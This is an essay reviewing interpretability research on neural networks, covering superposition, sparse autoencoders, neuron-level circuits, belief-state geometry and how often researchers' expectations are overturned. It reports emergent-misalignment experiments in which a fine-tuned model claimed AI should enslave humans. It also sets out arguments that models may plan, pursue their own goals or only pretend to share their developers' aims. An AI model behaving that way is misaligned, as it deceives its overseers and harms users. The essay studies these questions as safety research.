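A concept that occurs alone can be read perfectly. When two occur together, each can be read at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes single activations hard to interpret, since the first activation is −0.5 for both taxes and rain.

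Anthropic's researchers studied superposition in very small networks. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this work showed in 2022 that superposition is an efficient strategy when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. But the researchers had designed the task so that the network needed a strategy like this. The evidence that networks trained on real data also use superposition came largely from examples like the car and the cat.

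### The turn to sparse autoencoders

If a network packs concepts together only because they don't interfere, then which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and studying neurons one at a time reveals little. Two measurements from 2023 seemed to confirm this. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

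*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image network, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand than those based on principal components.

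*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and used SAEs to look for better units. If concepts overlap in the neurons, an SAE, which is a second, wider network, might separate them, as the three scores in the table separate dogs, taxes and rain. Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". It later applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and described the work in an article on its Transformer Circuits Thread.

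Features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked more readable than neurons, although SAEs can also find readable features in networks with random weights. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still reported a consensus in the field that researchers must move beyond the neuron as a unit of analysis.

### Small circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) questioned one part of that consensus, the belief that a circuit needs far more neurons than SAE features. The paper tested this belief on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example.

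To find a circuit, they estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference and kept those with the highest estimates. They then ablated all other units of the same kind by setting each to its average value. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and the difference falls to 0 when they ablate every unit. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. If ablating only the circuit leaves a difference of 0.2, its completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, so a perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

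Two changes of method closed the gap between neurons and SAE features. One was to use the neurons' activations themselves. Earlier comparisons, which were part of the case against neurons, had used the MLP layer's outputs to the residual stream. Each output is a weighted sum of the activations, so it mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

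They also changed how they estimated contributions. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the model's sensitivity to a unit over many steps between two inputs, and is noisy in deep networks. They switched to a method that replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations for the given input. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

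They also repeated Anthropic's experiment on cities and state capitals in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

This is strong evidence that researchers can trace circuits through neurons. Circuits made of neurons also have none of the error terms that leave SAE circuits partly unreadable. But the agreement test used only four simple sentence patterns, and a circuit of 200 neurons can work even if nobody can say what most of them do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many features of transcoders, the type of second network Anthropic used for Claude, are "neurons in disguise", which makes neurons and learned features look less different. It also notes that learned features had scored as more interpretable than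 single neurons on standard tests.

### The car and the cat reconsidered

Nick Cammarata found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and later started the OpenAI project that could explain so few neurons. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, and in October 2026 he argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. No later neuron in the car circuit uses the combination of dog detectors that supposedly stored the car, so the network had no hidden car feature to recover. Cammarata says he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

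Cammarata also reinterpreted the neuron that responded to cars and cats. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. People can find something in common between almost any two objects, so this explanation needs a further test, such as whether V shapes activate the neuron in images without cars or cats.

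Retraining InceptionV1 gave better evidence. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but made architectural changes that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. After retraining, between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network that runs out of neurons should start using the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Instead, the neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific kinds.

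A cleaner network doesn't show why the original was messy, so Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least readable neurons during training. They seemed to expand into neighbouring concepts, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so much of the evidence for this explanation comes from having watched neurons pick up concepts in that order.

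### What makes a neuron fire

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. In models like this one, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from its input, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole of the neuron. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

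This estimate can't be compared directly with the 1.7 per cent from 2023, because the model, the tools and the standard all changed. Counting each neuron's two poles separately also makes neurons look simpler. A neuron that responded to tax law when positive and to birdsong when negative would count as two poles, each responding to one topic.

The result also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of poles with one job changes with the cutoff for weak activations and with what counts as "one thing". He says he kept the figure because early readers felt lost without one. He estimates that about 97 per cent of poles are not arbitrary mixtures when judged on small samples of strong activations.

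Anthropic had earlier changed how neurons compute their output to make them more readable, but the model performed worse until the researchers added a normalisation step. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* quotes their later suspicion that this step let superposition back in through small activations. An audit that ignores small activations could miss this superposition.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much weak activations matter. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8 per cent) and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. On average, then, the model needs little from the weak activations, although an average can hide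 larger damage on rare kinds of text.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activity by which earlier components drove it and what later components did with its output. They called each group a mode. Texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

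They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, which they tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
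- A model wrote new text from the description, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest to pass, because even a rough description can separate passages about Colorado from random ones. The other two are more convincing, because a vague description wouldn't help much in predicting exact activations or setting a new record. All three mainly concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

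*NeuronScope* (January 2026), by contrast, describes many neurons as responding to distinct and often unrelated patterns. In three open language models, giving such neurons several descriptions predicted their activations better than existing methods that produce a description in a single pass. This need not contradict Goodfire's results, because *NeuronScope* groups the texts that activate a neuron, while Tigges and colleagues group the ways the network uses it.

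### What a neuron writes

A neuron can fire for many reasons and still have a simple effect. Whenever it fires, it adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If the list is (1, −2), an activation of 3 adds (3, −6) and an activation of −1 adds (−1, 2). Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these contributions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme.

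One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" when the model recalls either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what makes it fire, the neuron mixes hacking with the Bible, but what it writes serves the same function in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires, of the kind used in much earlier work, doesn't mention "John".

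In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This weakens another objection to studying neurons, that each layer might represent concepts differently.

The 1 per cent figure does not measure how many neurons are polysemantic, because the test covers only concepts contributed at the same time. A neuron that contributed one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would not fail it. The figure also depends on the J-lens, the tool Shone and Dunlap used to read the contributions, which estimates how a change inside the model affects its later output by averaging over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these positions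 add a lot of noise, and describe a version of the tool that discards the worst of them.

The meaning of a direction in a network's activations might also depend on its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the result doesn't show that ordinary neurons do. It raises the same doubt about SAE features, which researchers also interpret as directions with a fixed meaning.

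Shone and Dunlap then found that they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which fits the earlier evidence that facts are hard to trace to one place. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Researchers had taken the spread of facts over many neurons as a reason to avoid studying neurons, and this result suggests that a fact can be spread out and still be interpretable.

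*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a follow-up by the same researchers, tested whether readable neurons are useful for practical tasks. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

### How much of a model the neurons explain

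Someone who understood every neuron in a model would still have to explain how they work together. Several critics of Cammarata's essay focused on this gap. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

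Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The paper by Tigges and colleagues, which appeared three weeks after these criticisms, reports measurements that other people can repeat. This partly answers the charge that the essay was a hunch, but does much less to answer Hilton's objection about how much of a whole model anyone can explain.

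inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and asked how many neurons a model has to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which don't divide their MLPs into experts.

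| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The figure of 7.8 per cent also excludes neurons in the shared expert of Goodfire's model, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Counting them raises the share kept to about 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it decides which tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. The study had not yet included this check for Goodfire's model,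 where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

These results show that the low percentage in Goodfire's study is partly due to the choice of model and of which neurons to count, and that larger models have more to explain even as they become sparser. The neurons could still be readable, since a model could use 286,000 neurons for a token and each could have one clear function. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement don't conflict with the larger counts, because they account for one choice between two verb forms, while the larger counts cover everything that goes into a prediction.

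Whether a neuron looks meaningful also depends on the texts used to test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers want to understand models mainly in unfamiliar situations, where they may behave unexpectedly. The post proposes testing Goodfire's claims on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that does one job in ordinary text might do another on these inputs, and the modes that Tigges and colleagues found can include only uses that occurred in their data.

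### Connections that mean nothing

Even if every unit in a network is readable, some of the connections between units may be misleading. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines this in a one-layer transformer whose residual stream has only 256 numbers. Anthropic's researchers replaced the MLP layer with 4,096 transcoder features. They then calculated each unit's direct effect on every other unit it feeds into, which they call a virtual weight.

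In one test, the model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is a side effect of squeezing thousands of units through 256 numbers, not something the network learned because it was useful. The same thing happens in the example with two activations, where the directions for dogs and taxes overlap, so a neuron that writes "dog" also lowers the tax score by 0.5. The researchers call such connections interference weights.

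Most of them do little harm, because other contributions outweigh them. Removing the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. But a weight's size did not reliably indicate its importance, and useful weights were mixed with harmful ones. The useful weights also outnumbered the original transformer's 2.9 million parameters, so splitting the model into more readable units produced a description longer than the model's own weights.

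The experiment doesn't test Cammarata's claim directly, because it uses transcoder features instead of neurons, on the assumption that neurons are polysemantic. The researchers also suspect that a better set of units would need fewer connections. But neurons are connected through the same residual stream, so interpretable neurons could have misleading connections too.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because the residual stream has more need to compress information and superposition everywhere would create too much noise, which would probably not be worth correcting. A method that splits a model's weights into separate parts also found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Linsefors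 published this after the Goodfire studies, so it explains their results after the fact.

### Which part of the older belief was wrong

Researchers wrongly assumed that neurons are too tangled to serve as the units of a circuit. The evidence that they held this assumption is unusually good, because for several years they trained large second networks mainly to avoid working with neurons. Arora and colleagues contradicted the assumption with a direct comparison, and later studies from Goodfire and Anthropic's fellowship programme support their finding with different methods and models.

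Cammarata, who helped develop the original interpretation of the car circuit, later reversed it. He writes that the evidence had convinced him as well as much of the field, so he had no obvious reason to want it overturned. The reversal removes one of the best-known examples of superposition, but experiments on small networks still show that superposition can occur.

Researchers still disagree about whether most neurons in a language model have a single meaning. The answer depends on whether they look at what activates a neuron or what it outputs, and on how weak an activation they count. None of these studies includes a recorded prediction, although Cammarata has now published a number that others can check. The group behind the 23-model study has announced a labelling experiment to test the 90 per cent figure.

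The answer may also matter less to some researchers than it did in 2023. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully breaking models down into readable components. The team now prioritizes work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write out.

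## How often prior models were overturned, and why the count is uncertain

Most of the seven cases contain several claims, which fared differently. Graded claim by claim, the cases give the following record.

| Case | Expectation or claim | On record beforehand? | Grade | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | None about how transformers copy repeated text | No | Unforeseen mechanism | Holds, though heads also use partial matches |
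| Induction heads | In-context learning improves gradually during training | No | Failed assumption, weakly documented | The jump seems to mark copying, not learning from examples |
| Induction heads | Induction heads do most in-context learning | As a published hypothesis | Reversed claim, in part | Still holds in small attention-only models |
| Memorisation | Limited capacity explains generalisation | In theory, not as a forecast | Failed assumption | No agreed replacement |
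| Memorisation | Training past perfect accuracy only memorises | In practice, not as a forecast | Failed assumption | Grokking appears in many networks, under certain conditions |
| Memorisation | None about how a network adds modulo 113 | No | Unforeseen mechanism | Holds, but similar networks use other methods |
| Memorisation | The last layers memorise | As a published conclusion | Reversed claim | Particular neurons may still hold memorised items |
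| Memorisation | Finding a fact shows where to edit it | In methods, not as a forecast | Failed assumption | Evidence covers models of up to 6 billion parameters |
| Othello | Training on sequences yields only surface statistics | In arguments, not as a forecast | Failed assumption | Board found in other networks; weak evidence about language models |
| Othello | The network represents the board nonlinearly | As a published conclusion | Reversed claim | Linear probes work in other networks too |
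| Othello | A linear representation underlies the nonlinear one | Yes, by a second-hand account | Confirmed prediction | As above |
| Maze | The network has a single goal | Yes, at 80 per cent | Missed prediction, probably | A single goal remains possible |
| Maze | Changing 0.01 per cent of activations won't steer the network | Yes, at 60 per cent or more | Missed prediction | Steering works only for some destinations |
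| Maze | The mouse favours cheese near the corner | Yes, at 90 per cent | Confirmed prediction | Same result in 13 networks |
| Maze | Straight-line distance to the cheese matters | Yes, without a probability | Confirmed prediction, weakly | Expected sign in nine of 13 networks |
| Game playing | Strong networks use only heuristics | No | Failed assumption, weakly documented | More evidence of look-ahead in Leela |
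| Game playing | Agents without an explicit model can learn to plan | Yes, without a probability | Confirmed prediction, nearly | Researchers traced the mechanism in the weights |
| Game playing | A Sokoban agent doesn't compare plans | As a published conclusion | Reversed claim, in part | The agent doesn't fully meet the definition of search |
| Game playing | Finding an algorithm is enough to predict behaviour | No | Failed assumption, weakly documented | One similar error in a newer Leela |
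| Claude | The model improvises its rhymes | No | Failed assumption, weakly documented | Mixed results in open models |
| Claude | None about how the model adds 36 and 59 | No | Unforeseen mechanism | Outsiders can't repeat the study |
| Neurons | Neurons are too tangled to serve as units of circuits | In methods, not as a forecast | Failed assumption | Two other groups support the correction |
| Neurons | Dog neurons store a hidden car feature | As a published conclusion | Reversed claim | Superposition still occurs in very small networks |

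Of these 23 claims, 19 (83 per cent) ended in a surprise of some grade. Without the three unforeseen mechanisms and the four weakly documented assumptions, the figure is 12 of 16 (75 per cent). Only six of the claims had a prediction on record before the result, and four of those predictions came true at least loosely, so the share of surprises in this group is a third.

The gap probably exists partly because researchers have little reason to report what they expected unless the result contradicted it. If Claude had improvised its rhymes, as Anthropic guessed, Anthropic might never have mentioned the guess. The expectations researchers describe after seeing a result are therefore mostly ones that failed, unlike predictions recorded beforehand, which stay on record either way.

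These percentages can't be read as rates for the whole field, because the seven cases are notable findings, and surprising findings are more likely to become notable. Even in a random sample, four successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22 to 96 per cent. The totals also depend on how the claims are divided. Counting each answer to the maze questionnaire separately would add many recorded predictions, all about one small network.

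Most of the reversed claims rested on sound measurements that researchers had misinterpreted. Someone who always expected networks to be simpler than they look, or always messier, would have been wrong in several cases. Othello-GPT, Leela and Claude turned out to do more internal computation than many people had assumed, and neurons were tidier than expected. Memorised examples and facts were harder to locate than researchers had hoped.

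### A prediction derived from theory

Researchers have also published successful predictions together with the results, as Varma and colleagues did with ungrokking and Olsson and colleagues did with their modified one-layer models. Readers usually can't check whether such a prediction came before the results. The prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) is harder to discount, because the theory determines the exact shape that should appear inside the network.

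The theory concerns an observer who knows how a process produces its data but can't see what state the process is in. Suppose a process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the random digit is a 1 only half the time. The observer therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0.

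Shai and colleagues call these probabilities a belief state. The general rule for updating it is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η lists the current probabilities of the hidden states, and T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing token x while moving from each state to each other state. Dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**, the total probability of x, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Belief states contain more than a prediction of the next token. After the digits 0 and 1, the observer in the example knows that the random digit comes next. After 1 and 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has an even chance of being 0 or 1 in both cases, but the digit after it is always 0 in the first case and is 1 three times out of four in the second. A network trained only to predict the next token could ignore this difference without hurting its current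 prediction, but its prediction one step later would be worse. Shai and colleagues therefore expected transformers to keep track of the full belief state.

With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. In a process called Mess3, every hidden state can produce any of three tokens, so the observer never becomes certain. Each token moves all the points by its own fixed rule, so the full set of points is a fractal made of three squeezed copies of itself. Researchers can calculate this fractal without training a network.

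Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict Mess3 tokens. They calculated the correct belief state for every input, then used linear regression to read it from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The resulting points formed the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture alone. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have imposed the shape on unrelated activations.

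They then tested a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between these states in the network's activations matched the theoretical distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole geometry, so the researchers had to combine the activations from all layers to find it.

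This result confirmed an unusually exact prediction about what a network represents, although Shai and colleagues gave the prediction no probability and published it with the result. The theory didn't predict that belief states would be linearly readable. It doesn't require this, and someone had already built a transformer by hand that solved the second task without linearly readable belief states. The experiments also didn't test whether the network uses the belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a follow-up, partly fills this gap by describing how attention can carry out a restricted form of the update.

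It is less clear how far the result extends to language models. The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a purely artificial language shows little about what transformers do with a real one. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar shapes in a pretrained language model, where only one candidate group of features had support from both prediction and intervention.

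### Selective reporting

Surprises can look more common than they are if researchers publish them more often than expected results. Suppose 70 per cent of published findings contradict expectations, and researchers publish half of their surprising results and a tenth of their expected ones. Every 100 published findings would then be drawn from 140 surprising results and 300 expected ones, so surprises would make up about 32 per cent of all results.

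The factor of five is only an illustration. With a factor of two, the true share would be 54 per cent, and with a factor of ten it would be 19 per cent. Readers can therefore infer little about the true share from a published share of 70 per cent unless they know how researchers decide what to publish.

Researchers also select for clear results, which could bias the count in either direction. Lindsey and colleagues got no satisfying insight into most of the prompts they tried, and nobody knows whether the mechanisms behind the model's responses to those prompts would have confirmed their expectations.

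### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as predictable once one knows it, lowers the count of surprises because it makes people dismiss real ones as obvious. Selective reporting has the opposite effect. The reaction to emergent misalignment is a well-documented example of hindsight bias.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report training GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. They expected it to learn only to write insecure code. But 20 per cent of its answers to selected questions unrelated to coding were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

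Before announcing the emergent misalignment result in 2025, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each outcome on a long list. The list mixed the real results with plausible alternatives, so respondents couldn't tell which had happened. They rated the real results as highly surprising. After the announcement, many people on Twitter said they had expected it all along, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Mowshowitz thought most of them were misremembering. One commenter claimed to have predicted it, but had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways.

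The published peer reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* show a similar disagreement. One referee called the result very surprising. Another called it an "unexpected generalisation effect" in the first round, but wrote in the second that it wasn't surprising, because earlier work had found a single direction in language models' activations that controls refusal. This referee had suggested in the first round that the team investigate that direction.

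That may be a considered change of mind rather than hindsight bias, but the proposed explanation fits the evidence poorly. Betley and colleagues found that their models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, and that models trained to stop refusing did not become broadly misaligned.

Nobody has measured how strongly hindsight bias or selective reporting affects interpretability research, so the two can't be assumed to cancel out. Hindsight bias matters most where researchers left the least record of what they expected beforehand, as with the research on how Claude writes rhymes.

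### False surprises

A surprising finding can also be false. The maze team briefly had a false one when correlated features reversed the sign of a coefficient. More generally, a method may produce an interesting result no matter which network it is applied to.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, a test on pure noise finds an effect 5 per cent of the time, so 1,000 tests give about 50 false discoveries.

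In interpretability, the equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on a trained network with probes on 100 randomised copies. To calculate the *p*-value, it counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, adds one, and divides by 101, so *p* is about 0.01 if no copy scores that well.

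In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat random guessing at every layer, but the trained network did not differ reliably from the randomised networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed reliably. The other layers still contained the information, but much of it came from the words themselves and remained after passing through random layers.

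A third test concerned claims that language models contain a map of the world. Researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word representations at the model's input already explained about 45 per cent of the variation, and still explained 38 per cent after passing through randomised layers. The trained layers did reliably better by the end of the network, so the finding held, but they added much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

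Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it. The language model then used its descriptions to judge whether highlighted words activated the features.

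In many settings, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random representation, and the scores fell to near chance. The features from random networks had some meaning, but many simply detected a single word, such as "papers" or "trainers". In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, but this difference didn't show up in the average scores. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a good score doesn't prove an SAE has found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

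Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this test, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.

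These results cast doubt on surprises that rest only on a readable feature or an accurate probe, but some of the seven cases have further evidence. Li and colleagues, studying Othello, and Jenner and colleagues, studying chess, compared their probes with probes on a random network, and the probes on the trained networks did far better. The findings about Claude rely on interventions in the model as well as on readable features.

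Interventions can mislead too, when a network has backup components. Suppose components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A or only B always reproduces the output. If two teams each published one of these circuits, the later paper would look like a reversal of the earlier one. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 would show that A affects the output, and the same test on B would show that B does too. In a large network, researchers often don't know which interventions would reveal such a backup.

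### How well experts forecast AI results

Forecasting studies avoid some of these problems because they record expectations before people know the results. But the best examples concern how models behave or perform, not the mechanisms inside them.

The survey on emergent misalignment, for example, can't show how often researchers are wrong, because it covered a single discovery that the team already knew to be striking. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described it to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes the responses as a sign of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding.

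The respondents may also have been less wrong than they seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. A prediction of no consistent effect would have been right for the other ten.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested forecasts on a larger set of questions. For each question, they described two competing research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them. Five experts in language processing, from a pool of 25, judged each of 45 pairs. The majority was right 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised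 the figure to 60 per cent, but the researchers picked those experts by their scores on the same questions.

The experts also agreed less than it appears. On average, 75.1 per cent of their answers matched the majority view, but if five people answered by tossing coins, 69 per cent of their answers would match it, because each person's own answer counts towards the majority.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of earlier papers and gave it a search tool. It was right on 64.4 per cent of the same pairs and 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585, so the experts' questions were probably harder than average. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34 to 64 per cent, and they spent an average of only nine minutes on each answer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also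 found that small models trained for the task could match or beat leading general-purpose ones.

The study by Wen and colleagues is good evidence that experts struggle to predict which of two methods will work better. It provides little evidence about interpretability, because the researchers filtered out papers aimed at understanding models. Predicting which of two plausible, closely matched methods will win may also be harder than predicting whether a network represents a game board.

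For mechanisms, the nearest equivalent is the few public forecasts about the maze network. Estimating how often researchers' expectations fail, with a margin of error of ±10 percentage points, would take about 100 independent predictions on questions not chosen for their surprising answers.

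## What the record implies for safety arguments about model internals

Arguments about AI safety often depend on a premise about what goes on inside a neural network, and people usually hold that premise as an intuition. The seven cases bear on five common arguments, two of them reassuring and three alarming:

- A next-word predictor can't plan, so a language model can't plot against anyone.
- Training tends to produce an internal optimiser with a goal of its own, which may not be the goal its developers intended.
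- Most goals that would make a network behave well in training are bad ones, so an advanced AI will probably only pretend to share its developers' aims.
- Networks are too tangled for anyone to check.
- A dangerous intention would show up inside a network as one readable feature, so researchers could detect it.

### Whether next-word predictors can plan

When researchers suppressed the rhyme Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, the words leading up to the rhyme changed. This is strong evidence against a premise of the argument that language models can't plan, namely that a network that outputs one token at a time computes nothing about later tokens. One sound counterexample is enough to refute that premise. Leela's look-ahead is weaker evidence, because Leela learned to match the results of a chess search, which rewards looking ahead more directly than predicting text does.

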